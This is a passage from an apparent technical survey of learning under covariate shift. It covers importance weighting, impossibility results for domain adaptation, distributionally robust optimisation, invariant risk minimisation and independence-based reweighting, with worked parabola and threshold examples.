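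With enough data, the unweighted method still finds the true function if the class contains it. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) examines the case where the class does not contain the true function, for instance because the class consists of smooth functions and the true function has a jump. Unweighted kernel ridge regression then converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, and the weighted version converges to the best approximation for the test inputs. A more flexible class tends to reduce the need for weights, since it can usually get closer to the true function, but flexibility alone does not remove that need. Gogolashvili and colleagues think this fits the finding that very large models are often more robust to covariate shift.

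### Misspecified parametric models

For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues use a more extreme version of the parabola example. They fit a line through the origin to y = x² plus noise, with training inputs centered at −10 and test inputs at +10, both with standard deviation 1. With unlimited data, the unweighted slope is about −10.2, while the best slope for the test inputs is about +10.2. At x = 10, the unweighted line predicts −102, while the true value is 100.

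Exact weights give the right slope in the limit of infinite training data, so test inputs are valuable in principle, but they would not help in practice. The training and test means are 20 standard deviations apart, and the second moment of the weights is exp(400), a number with 174 digits. No training set of realistic size would contain even one positive input.

To prove their finite-sample guarantee for weighting, Ge and colleagues therefore assume that the density ratio never exceeds some limit W. Under this assumption, the excess test loss again shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with weighted quantities in place of the Fisher information. They also construct a misspecified problem in which no method beats weighting by more than a constant factor. This result is much weaker than their result for correct models, because it shows only that such a problem exists, not that weighting is optimal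 in general.

### When a single model is best everywhere

A misspecified model does not always need weights. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, illustrate this by fitting straight lines to different curves. If the curve is a strongly bent cubic, no line fits all of it, but one line fits the middle well, and weighting helps if the test inputs lie there. If the curve stays very close to the best line, weighting barely helps, whatever the test distribution. A curve can also be straight except at one point, which might represent a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared without treatment. Weights would then matter only if a large share of the test cases were like that patient.

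What counts is whether one model in the class is best at every input. Wen and colleagues call this pointwise domination. A model θ* dominates if, for every input x and every other model θ in the class,

E[ℓ(f_θ*(x), y) | x] ≤ E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y) | x].

This condition does not depend on the input distribution, so a dominating model is the best choice for any test distribution. When the loss is −log p(y | x), a correctly specified class always contains a dominating model. If a class has only one model, that model is dominating, however bad it is, because there are no others to compare it with. Wen and colleagues say that the condition almost never holds on real data.

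They replace it with a weaker condition that covers only the shifts a developer considers possible. They describe it as a game in which the learner picks a model and an adversary then picks weights that make its loss as large as possible:

min_θ max_α (1/n) Σ w_α(x_i) ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i), where w_α(x) = Σ_j α_j k_j(x).

In practice they also add a penalty for complicated models. The weights must average 1 over the training data, and each α_j must lie between 0 and a cap B. The functions k_j determine which shifts the adversary can produce. If they mark men and women, the adversary can change the sex ratio but not the mix of patients within each sex. If they are narrow bell-shaped curves, it can move weight towards any small region. The developer can set this up without test data but, if unlabelled test inputs are available, can also require the weighted training data to have the same averages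 as those inputs.

A model is a dominant strategy if its loss is at least as low as every other model's under all the weights the adversary may choose. If such a model exists, the developer can use it for every allowed shift without density ratios. Otherwise, whichever model the developer picks, another model would have lower loss under some allowed shift.

Unweighted training finds a dominant strategy if one exists, provided that equal weights lie in the interior of the adversary's set, so that the weights can move slightly away from equal in any allowed direction. Suppose that θ† is a dominant strategy. Both θ† and the unweighted model have the lowest possible loss under equal weights, so they tie there. Under any other allowed weights, the unweighted model's loss is at least as high as that of θ†. The difference between the two losses is linear in the weights α, and a linear function that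 is never negative on the set but equals zero at an interior point must be zero everywhere on it. The unweighted model therefore ties with θ† under all the allowed weights.

This leads to a test that needs only training data. The developer compares the worst-case losses of the unweighted model and the model that solves the game. The two losses are equal if there is a dominant strategy, so a clear difference means there is none and weighting could help. Wen and colleagues proved that the worst-case losses on a finite sample converge to the true ones, and they judge the difference with a t-test. White had used a related idea in econometrics in 1981, when he reweighted data to detect misspecification. If a regression model is correct, the fitted parameters should stay about the same whatever the weights.

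However, equal losses do not prove that a dominant strategy exists. The parabola used earlier is a counterexample if the adversary can only reweight the two halves of the interval, although Wen and colleagues consider such exceptions contrived and never found one in their experiments. With this adversary, the unweighted line already has the lowest possible worst-case loss, 0.089, even though the right weights would make the error 16 times smaller for either buyer. If the adversary can reweight each quarter of the interval separately, the worst-case losses are 0.110 for the unweighted line and 0.091 for the winner of the game, so the test detects the problem. The test's result therefore depends on how finely the developer describes the possible shifts.

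A positive test also doesn't supply the weights. A developer without test inputs can instead try a richer model class and run the test again.

### When test inputs are not enough

The results so far assume covariate shift and, when they use weights, some overlap. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked what a learner can be sure of given labelled training data, unlabelled test inputs and the covariate shift assumption. Their examples use threshold classifiers on the interval [0, 1], which predict 1 below a cut-off t and 0 from t upwards.

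Suppose that the training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and that the true label is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Among classifiers that predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it, the best one for the training data has its cut-off at 0.7 and is wrong only between 0.9 and 1, a tenth of the data. If all the test inputs lie in that region, its test error is 100%. Importance weighting gives the training examples there a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 0, which moves the best cut-off to 1 and reduces the test error to zero.

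In a companion example, the training data and the test inputs are the same as before, but every test input has the label 0. Weighting now moves the cut-off from 0.7 to 1, which raises the test error from 0% to 100%. A learner cannot tell the two cases apart because they differ only in the test labels, which it does not have.

This companion example violates the covariate shift assumption. An input of 0.95 has the label 1 in training and 0 in test, so the distribution of Y given X has changed. Ben-David and colleagues modified the example so that the assumption holds, and showed that every learner can fail even under this assumption.

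The proof uses a very fine grid on the region between 0.9 and 1. The training inputs in that region fall only on odd-numbered grid points and all have the label 1. The test inputs fall only on even-numbered points, whose labels are all 1 in one possible world and all 0 in another. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no input appears in both training and test, so no input's label can change between them. The learner gets the same data in both worlds. Whatever it predicts at an even point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its test errors in the two worlds add up to 100%. Its error is therefore at least 50% in one of them, however much data it has and whatever method it uses.

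The class contains a good classifier for each world. If the even points are labelled 1, a cut-off of 1 makes no errors on the test data and misclassifies about a fifth of the training data. If they are labelled 0, a cut-off of 0.7 makes no errors on the test data and misclassifies about a tenth of the training data. These training errors shrink as the awkward region gets narrower. So the covariate shift assumption is not enough for learning, even if the learner also knows that some classifier in the class does well on both distributions.

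It is also not enough for the input distributions to look alike. Ben-David and colleagues spread the same odd-and-even construction over all of [0, 1] and labelled every training point 0. Every interval then has nearly the same probability in training and test, so the two input distributions are nearly indistinguishable using threshold classifiers. The test labels could still be all 0 or all 1.

The two conditions are sufficient together. A 2006 result shows that a classifier's test error differs from its training error by at most λ + D. Here λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any classifier in the class achieves. D measures how much the probability of a region where two classifiers in the class disagree can differ between the training and test distributions. For threshold classifiers, these regions are intervals. If both λ and D are small, unweighted training works. Because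 the bound does not assume covariate shift, Ben-David and colleagues call that assumption "in a sense irrelevant" here.

Unlabelled test inputs are enough to estimate D, but λ depends on the test labels. About two-thirds of the error bounds listed in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain a term that, like λ, cannot be estimated. A developer can therefore use test inputs to find out that such a bound is useless, but not to confirm that it is good.

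### How much the impossibility results depend on odd examples

The grid examples lack overlap, since no test input can occur in training. Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving the missing even points a tiny training probability would not change the outcome. The change would matter with unlimited data, because the learner would eventually see labels at the even points, but it hardly matters for any given sample. If the even points have a total training probability of one in a billion, a training set of a million examples has about a 0.1% chance of containing any. The density ratio there would be a billion, so even the exact weights would be useless.

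Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that even with overlap, the total number of training and test examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, and when a small model class contains a perfect classifier for the test distribution. The result is consistent with the theorem of Ge and colleagues because their theorem assumes the class is correct for both training and test inputs. A class can contain a perfect classifier for the test inputs and still be wrong for the training data, as in the first threshold example.

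Ben-David and Urner also prove that, in some settings, most of this large sample can consist of unlabelled test inputs. The learner then needs only about as many labelled training examples as it would without a shift. Unlabelled test inputs therefore provably help in these settings, although a learner may need a great many of them.

Another objection is that neighbouring points in real problems rarely have opposite labels, yet worst-case theorems give such cases as much importance as plausible ones. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, avoid this by averaging over a known joint prior on the training distribution, the test distribution and the true classifier. The best possible learner computes the probability of each classifier given the data, then predicts the most probable label at each test input.

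They measure the difficulty that remains by the label uncertainty U. This is the average entropy of the label at a test input, given everything the learner has seen. For two labels, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the label is certain. If e is the lowest error that any learner can achieve on the observed data, their bound for two labels implies that

e(1 − e) ≥ U²/4.

In one of their examples, the true cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The test inputs are spread evenly over the same range, and the training inputs lie between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2. The training labels give no information about where the cut-off is, so U is 0.72 bits and the bound implies an error of at least 15%. The best learner guesses a cut-off of 0 and is wrong 25% of the time on average. More test inputs would not reduce this error, because it stays the same even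 if the learner knows both input distributions exactly. If the training inputs extend inwards to −½ and ½, the average error drops to about 6%.

In another example, the training inputs lie on a vertical line segment centred on the origin, and the test inputs lie on a parallel segment one unit to the right, centred at an unknown height c. The true classifier separates points above and below the straight line from the origin to the centre of the test segment. A learner can tell from the training labels which side has the label 1, and can find c from the average height of the test inputs, so with enough of both it makes no errors. Without test inputs, any fixed classifier is wrong about half the time on average over a wide range of possible heights.

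The test inputs are so informative here because the learner knows in advance that the boundary passes through their centre. Covariate shift, as usually defined, assumes no such link between p_test(x) and the distribution of Y given X.

### Representations chosen without the test distribution

Many methods for unseen environments convert the inputs into a representation, such as a short list of learned features, and then train a predictor on it. Researchers hope that a good representation will carry over to new environments. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, proved that nobody can guarantee this without information about the test distribution. They compared the chosen representation with a constant one, which discards the input, so the predictor always gives the same answer.

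If the representation does better than the constant in some test environment whose inputs never occur in training, its predictor must disagree with the constant on some input x outside the training data. Ruan and colleagues construct a new test environment in which nearly all the cases are x, the constant's answer is correct for them, and the few remaining cases come from the training distribution. The constant is then almost always right and the learned representation almost always wrong. Covariate shift still holds, because the training data don't restrict the label of x. For example, suppose a sepsis model developed on adults raises an alert for a certain kind of newborn. In a neonatal ward full of such newborns, none of whom has sepsis, a model that never raises an alert would do better.

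There are infinitely many of these bad environments for every good one, but the theorem does not establish how likely they are. It also does not cover test environments whose inputs can all occur in training. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the theorem may explain why domain generalisation methods have struggled to beat unweighted training on standard benchmarks. That is plausible but does not follow from the theorem, since nobody designed the benchmark environments to make a particular model fail.

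Other information can take the place of a sample from the test distribution. Ruan and colleagues point to image captions, because a photograph and a sketch of a dog often have similar captions. A representation trained to match images with their captions can therefore group the two together without labels for the eventual task. The developer still uses knowledge about the test environments, namely that captions preserve what matters and mostly leave out the picture's style.

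### What follows when the test distribution is unseen

Most of these theorems assume the learner has unlabelled test inputs. Of the seven groups of hardness results that Redko and colleagues tabulate, only one includes the case of no test data. The impossibility results still apply to that case, because a learner with test inputs can always ignore them. A learner without test inputs therefore cannot have a better worst case, and it also fails on the grid examples.

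Positive results carry over to unseen test data only if the method does not use test inputs. The theorem of Ge and colleagues carries over, and so does the guarantee for a small λ + D, although a developer without test inputs cannot check that D is small. Guarantees for weighting do not carry over because weighting uses test inputs, and the developer's loss from not having them can be as large as possible.

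The first threshold example shows this if there are two potential buyers. The training inputs again cover [0, 1] evenly, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. The first buyer's inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, and the second's between 0.7 and 0.9. Covariate shift and overlap hold for both, and the density ratio never exceeds 10. With a sample of either buyer's inputs and enough training data, weighting finds a cut-off with almost no errors for that buyer. Without such a sample, the developer must choose one cut-off for both. Any cut-off below 0.9 is wrong on all of the first buyer's cases, and any cut-off above 0.9 is wrong on all of the second's. A classifier with two cut-offs would serve both buyers, and unweighted training would find it.

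## Guarantees from a declared set of shifts or from several training environments

A developer without test inputs can instead make an assumption about the test distribution. One option is to declare which test distributions are possible and train for the worst of them. The other is to assume that some relation between inputs and outcome is the same in every environment, and to look for that relation by comparing several training environments. Both can yield guarantees, but only for test distributions that satisfy the assumption.

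### Training for the worst declared case

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, minimises the worst loss over a declared set 𝒬 of test distributions:

min_h max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(h(x), y)].

As in the game of Wen and colleagues, an adversary in effect picks the distribution after seeing the model.

Suppose the developer in the parabola example knows only that the buyer's inputs lie in [0, 2]. The set then contains every distribution on that interval, and the worst-case loss is the largest squared error at any single input. For the unweighted line, 2x − 2/3, this is 0.444, at both ends of the interval. The line with the smallest worst-case loss is 2x − 1/2, whose squared error never exceeds 0.25. But for the buyer in [0, 1], switching to this line raises the mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.117. With a sample of that buyer's inputs, the developer could have reduced it to 0.0056.

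If the developer declares only the two buyers, the unweighted line is already the minimax choice, as it was against an adversary who could reweight only the two halves of the interval. In the threshold example, declaring the two buyers does not help either, because every cut-off has a worst-case error of 100%.

The adversary's weights depend on the losses and on the declared set, whereas a density ratio depends on the buyer's inputs and is the same whatever model the developer fits. For example, least squares produces the line 2x − 1/2 if the adversary puts a quarter of the weight at x = 0, half at x = 1 and a quarter at x = 2, the three inputs where that line's error is largest.

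Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, proved that fixed weights can reproduce the minimax model if the loss, the model family and the declared set are convex (and the last two are also compact). A developer generally has to solve the minimax problem to find those weights. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample, the minimax model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

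### Divergence balls

A common choice for 𝒬 is a divergence ball, which contains every distribution that is close enough to the training distribution. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure closeness by averaging a convex function f of the density ratio over the training distribution, and require the result to be at most ρ. With f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, this is a limit on the ratio's second moment:

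E_train[w²] ≤ 1 + 2ρ.

If ρ is 1/2, the ball contains every test distribution for which importance weighting would keep an effective sample size of at least half the data. Both parabola buyers' distributions are just within the ball. The adversary weights each example in proportion to how far its loss exceeds a threshold, and gives no weight to examples below it. Duchi and Namkoong call training against this adversary "importance-weighted loss minimization without a known target domain".

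The adversary can reweight pairs of inputs and outcomes, so the ball also covers changes in Y given X. This breadth is a problem in classification, where Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that DRO over a divergence ball gives the classifier that is best for the training distribution.

The reason is easiest to see when the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The adversary can raise the error only by moving weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, so the worst-case error depends only on the training error e. For the ball above with ρ = 1/2, it is e + √(e(1 − e)) as long as e is at most 1/2. A classifier with 10% training error has a worst-case error of 40%, and one with 20% has a worst-case error of 60%. Ranking classifiers by worst-case error therefore gives the same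 order as ranking them by training error.

Developers normally train with a smoother loss. Hu and colleagues showed that, for binary classifiers, DRO then behaves like unweighted training with a steeper version of that loss, which mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. In regression, the steeper loss can make the model more robust because the model is tested with the same loss used in training, but outliers are still a danger. For classification, they propose restricting the adversary to shifts with a known structure.

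### Mixtures of known groups

One such structure is a division of the training data into groups. In the group DRO of Sagawa and colleagues, the test distribution can be any mixture of the groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the objective is

min_h max_g E_g[ℓ(h(x), y)],

where E_g is the average over group g. The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with high losses and then updates the model using the new weights.

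In one of their tasks, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. To use these groups, the developer has to know in advance that backgrounds might mislead the model, and needs the background recorded for each training image and enough examples of each combination. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, and a model's training loss on so few images can be much lower than its loss on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes.

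*Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) uses the same kind of set for models trained on data from many phones or other clients. "Agnostic" here means that the learner does not know which mixture of clients will use the model. Unlike Kuang and colleagues' learner, it has labelled data from every part of the mixture.

They prove that pooling the data can be worse than minimax training even with unlimited data. In their example there are two clients with equal amounts of data and only one possible input. The outcome is always 1 for the first client, and 0 or 1 with equal probability for the second. Pooled training predicts a 75% chance of a 1. Under the logarithmic loss, −log p(y), this costs 0.29 on the first client and 0.84 on the second. The minimax prediction is 50%, which costs 0.69 on both. The worst case improves by 0.14, while the first client's loss more than doubles.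 (This is not covariate shift, since the two clients have different outcomes for the same input.)

When there are very many clients, Mohri and colleagues prefer to cluster them into groups, but they warn that the model can perform badly on some domains if there are too few groups or the range of mixtures is too narrow.

### All subpopulations above a minimum size

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, need no group labels. They declare that the test inputs come from some subpopulation that makes up at least a share α₀ of the training population, and that the distribution of Y given X is the same in all subpopulations. The density ratio then cannot exceed 1/α₀. The worst-case loss has a convenient form,

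min_η { (1/α₀) E_train[(r(x) − η)₊] + η },

where r(x) is the expected loss at input x and (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero. This is the average of r(x) over the worst α₀ of the inputs.

Restricting the shift to X matters when outcomes are noisy. In one of their examples, the model is a line through the origin, the loss is the absolute error, and the outcome is |x|, with noise added only for positive x. Positive inputs make up 85% of the data. Unweighted training gives a slope of 1, which fits the positive inputs but has an average error of 1 on the negative ones. An adversary that can reweight pairs of inputs and outcomes mostly picks positive inputs with very noisy outcomes. An adversary that can reweight only the inputs picks those with a high expected loss, which are mainly negative. The slope then moves towards 0, where the average error on negative inputs is 0.5.

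The parabola has no noise, so its minimax line is easy to calculate. It is 2x − 2/3 + (1 − α₀)³/6.

| Smallest share, α₀ | Minimax line | Its average error on [0, 2] | Its error on the worst subpopulation | Unweighted line's error on its own worst subpopulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 2x − 0.667 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 1/2 | 2x − 0.646 | 0.089 | 0.152 | 0.153 |
| 1/10 | 2x − 0.545 | 0.104 | 0.227 | 0.328 |
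| Close to 0 | 2x − 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.25 | 0.444 |

When α₀ is 1/2, the set contains both buyers, but the minimax line is almost the same as the unweighted one. The worst half of the inputs is clustered near 0, 1 and 2 rather than being [0, 1] or [1, 2], and no line can do much better on those inputs. The two lines differ visibly only when the set allows smaller subpopulations.

The method's main difficulty is that r(x) is an expected loss, and a developer usually sees only one outcome for each x. To estimate r(x) anyway, Duchi and colleagues assume that it changes smoothly with x. The estimation error in their guarantee shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)) with d input variables, so with ten variables, halving it takes 2,048 times as much data. Their method did better in experiments, and they suspect the guarantee is too pessimistic.

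They also discuss sets that are too broad or too narrow. The set may be too broad if only one variable, such as location, is likely to shift, in which case the developer can restrict the adversary to that variable. It may be too narrow if an unrecorded variable, such as income, affects the outcome and differs between groups, because Y given X then changes too, and they propose a larger set for this case.

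### How large the set should be

Declaring too large a set of shifts makes the model overly conservative. The line 2x − 1/2, for example, gives the buyer in [0, 1] an error 21 times higher than necessary. The guarantee no longer applies, however, if the set is too small to include the real shift. If the parabola continues beyond 2 and the buyer has an input of 3, the line's squared error there is 12.25, or 49 times its maximum on [0, 2].

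Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived a bound that contains both risks. Their set is a Wasserstein ball. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one into the other, so the ball can include inputs that never occur in training. If d is the distance between training and test, r the radius of the ball and L a limit on how fast the loss can change, the bound can be written as

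excess test loss ≤ L · max(d − r, 0) + C(r) + remainder.

The first term accounts for the error added when the set does not reach the test distribution, and it disappears once r equals d. The second accounts for the error added by guarding against every distribution in the set, and it grows with r. The remainder includes sampling error and does not depend on r. Unweighted training has a similar bound with L · d in place of the first two terms. Most earlier guarantees required the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grew, so they covered sampling error but not a lasting shift.

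The developer cannot work out d from the bound. Li and colleagues consider reliable learning generally impossible when nothing is known about the shift, so they study cases where the developer knows something about it. They compare DRO with robust satisficing, in which the developer sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius, and the method minimises how fast the loss can rise above that level as the test distribution moves away from the training distribution. DRO with r = d is the better choice if the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better if the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. These comparisons rest on upper bounds and are supported by simulations of inventory decisions.

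The shape of the set matters as well as its size, because a badly shaped set has to be very large to contain the true distribution, as Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) point out in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They start with a model that predicts a distribution of outcomes for each input and check it against held-out outcomes. If 70% of the outcomes for one kind of case fall below the predicted median, their method moves the set downwards for such cases. The better this correction, the smaller the radius can be. But the held-out outcomes have to come from the distribution that the developer cares about, so the method corrects a faulty model and does not protect against a shift that has produced no data.

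Duchi and Namkoong suggest that developers who have only training data choose f and ρ using deliberately unrepresentative validation sets, for example by grouping the data by outcome. They call this a heuristic and say the general question remains open. The approach relies on the future shift being similar to the differences within the training data.

Training data can at least show which shifts would matter. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) calculates the smallest shift that would reduce a fitted coefficient to zero and expresses it as a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.63 means that a shift as large as dropping 37% of the population would be enough. The paper applies this to Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with almost identical fitted lines. In the first data set, which is roughly linear, the value is 0.465 if everything can shift and 0 if only X can, so no shift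 in X alone would remove the slope. In the second, which follows a curve, the value is 0.63 in both cases. A developer could therefore safely leave shifts in X out of the declared set for the first data set but not for the second.

### Relations that hold in every environment

All these sets limit how far the test distribution can move, and in fields such as medicine a developer may have no basis for choosing a limit. Invariance methods allow some parts of the distribution to change without limit but assume that another part does not change.

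*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, which assumes that the direct causes of Y produce it in the same way in every environment. Environments may differ in any other way. The developer tests whether each subset of the inputs predicts Y in the same way in all training environments, and keeps the subsets that pass. With high probability, the true set of causes is among them, in which case any input that belongs to every remaining subset is a cause. If the environments hardly differ, many subsets pass, and they may have no input in common.

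This works on recorded variables such as age and blood pressure, but the pixels of an image are not causes of its label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn the stable features, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their method, IRM, looks for a representation φ of the inputs and a predictor w on top of it:

min_{φ, w} Σ_e L_e(w ∘ φ), such that w is the best predictor on φ in every environment e.

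Here L_e is the expected loss in environment e. Under squared loss, the condition means that the average outcome for a given value of φ(x) is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

The assumption is weaker than covariate shift, because the distribution of Y given all the inputs may change as long as the distribution of Y given φ(x) does not. Under covariate shift, a representation that keeps all the inputs meets the condition. With a flexible enough model, IRM then gives the same predictor as unweighted training, so it can help such a model only if some relation between inputs and outcome changes.

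Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, illustrate this with a simplified version of a task with coloured digits. The label is +1 or −1, and the two inputs are shape and colour. Shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. A model trained without weighting relies mostly on colour because it is the better predictor in both. If colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time in the test environment, the model is wrong 90% of the time there. IRM uses only shape and is wrong 25% of the time in every environment.

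### Counterexamples and replies

The condition in IRM is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. The penalty is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a constant would not improve them in any training environment. Kamath and colleagues showed that this weaker condition can admit the wrong predictors. Their counterexample uses half the mean squared error as the loss. The shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while the colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

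| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the weaker condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The version that developers can run does worse in the test environment than unweighted training, even with unlimited data, and adding more training environments of the same kind does not fix this. However, the weaker condition does find the right predictor in the earlier example, and Arjovsky and colleagues proved that it works for a family of linear problems when there are enough environments and they vary sufficiently.

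*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how many training environments IRM needs. In the paper's model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and d_e other features have a relation to the label that varies between environments. If the inputs are a linear function of all these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, it uses some of the varying features.

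For example, suppose that two features of a scanner's images are associated with a disease, with strengths 1 and 2 at one hospital and 2 and 1 at another. If the features are equally noisy, their sum has a strength of 3 at both hospitals and looks stable. At a third hospital with strengths of −1 and −2, the sum would have a strength of −3, so its association with the disease would be reversed. Data from that hospital would reveal the problem, but images can have thousands of such features, and few developers have data from thousands of hospitals.

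When the inputs are a nonlinear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised IRM objective and behaves like the best invariant predictor on almost all training data. Far from the training data, it behaves like the unweighted model, and its accuracy is close to zero if the unstable relations are reversed there.

Kamath and colleagues note that this construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise each one. They also report an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat unweighted training only if the environments overlap substantially. This argument answers the counterexample by limiting IRM to environments that share many inputs but differ in how some of those inputs relate to the outcome.

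Some later methods require a model to have the same loss in every environment. This requirement fails when the distribution of the stable features differs between environments. Suppose a good model is wrong for 5% of non-smokers and 20% of smokers at every hospital. Its error is 6.5% at a hospital where 10% of patients smoke and 12.5% at one where half smoke, so a penalty on unequal losses would count against the model even though it is already invariant.

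*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) compares the losses after reweighting the environments to the same mix of stable features. Reweighting the second hospital's patients so that 10% are smokers makes both errors 6.5%. These importance weights go from one training environment to another, so they require no test data. For a linear model, the method provably discards the unstable features, but it again requires more environments than unstable features. The developer also has to learn which features are stable while estimating the weights.

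### Shifts that no training environment shows

If colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both training environments, colour looks as stable as shape. IRM then keeps both inputs, and the model is wrong 90% of the time if colour's relation to the label reverses at test time. More data from the same two environments would not help. Inputs that never occur in training cause a similar problem because the training data do not restrict their outcomes. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) derives an error bound that remains meaningful in this case, but estimating it requires labelled data from the test distribution.

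If the data cannot reveal a shift, the developer has to specify it. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) assumes that the developer can draw a graph of which variables cause which and mark the links that may change. The paper describes a model that uses one hospital's records to predict death within three years. For 68% of laboratory tests, the time at which staff ordered the test predicted death better than the result did. Ordering times depend on hospital policy, so a developer could mark that link as unstable without data from a second hospital. The framework then identifies predictors that remain valid however much the marked links change.

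The guarantee covers only the marked links, and only if the graph is right. Several predictors can be stable under the same shifts but differ in accuracy. Subbaswamy and colleagues found that the most commonly studied stable predictors generally do not have the lowest worst-case error. In their partly simulated experiments, predictors with lower worst-case error performed worse on average.

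## Reweighting without test data by making the features independent

A developer who has neither several training environments nor a causal graph can still use weights. A density ratio needs a target distribution, but that target need not be the buyer's. Researchers in a field called stable learning build an artificial target from the training data. In it, each feature has the same distribution as in training, but all the features are independent of each other. For an input x with p features, the weight is then

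w(x) = p_train(x_1) p_train(x_2) ⋯ p_train(x_p) / p_train(x_1, …, x_p).

The numerator is the product of the marginal densities, which describe each feature on its own, and the denominator is the joint density. The training data are enough to estimate both.

Suppose two binary features are each 1 in half of the training cases and agree in 80% of them. If they were independent, they would agree in 50%. Agreeing cases therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and disagreeing cases get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In a training set of 1,000, the 800 agreeing cases then have a total weight of 500, as do the 200 disagreeing cases. The effective sample size is 1000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640, or 64% of the data.

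*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) estimates these weights without estimating any density. Its method, SRDO, creates artificial rows by drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's column, which makes the features independent. A classifier then learns to tell artificial rows from real ones, and the odds it gives that a row is artificial are the row's weight. In the example, the features agree in 50% of artificial rows and 80% of real rows, so the odds for a row where they agree are again 0.625. This is the classifier method for ordinary importance weighting, with shuffled training data in place of the test sample.

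### How an unstable feature gets a coefficient

The weighted loss estimates how well a model would do in an imaginary population with independent features. Kuang and colleagues explain why a model fitted to that population might do well elsewhere. In their set-up, the outcome is

Y = Sβ_S + g(S) + ε,

where S contains the stable features, g(S) the curved and interaction terms, and ε is noise. The fitted model is linear in S and the unstable features V, and omits g(S).

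The true coefficient of V is zero. But suppose there is one stable and one unstable feature, both with mean zero. With unlimited data, least squares gives V the coefficient

b_V = E[V g(S)] / E[V²] + (E[VS] / E[V²]) (β_S − b_S),

where b_S is the fitted coefficient of S. The first term appears when V is correlated with the omitted term and partly stands in for it. The second appears when V is correlated with S and the coefficient of S is itself wrong. If S and V are independent, E[V g(S)] and E[VS] are both zero, and so is b_V.

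For example, let S₁, S₂ and V each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, with S₁ and S₂ independent. The outcome is S₁ + S₂ + S₁S₂, and V equals the product S₁S₂ in 80% of the training cases. V is uncorrelated with S₁ and with S₂, but its correlation with the product, which the linear model omits, is 0.6. Unweighted least squares therefore gives S₁ + S₂ + 0.6V. As in the first example, the independence weights are 0.625 where V equals the product and 2.5 where it does not. Least squares with these weights gives S₁ + S₂.

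| Share of test cases where V equals S₁S₂ | Error of the unweighted model | Error with independence weights | Error with weights for that test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (as in training) | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 1.36 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 2.08 | 1 | 0.64 |

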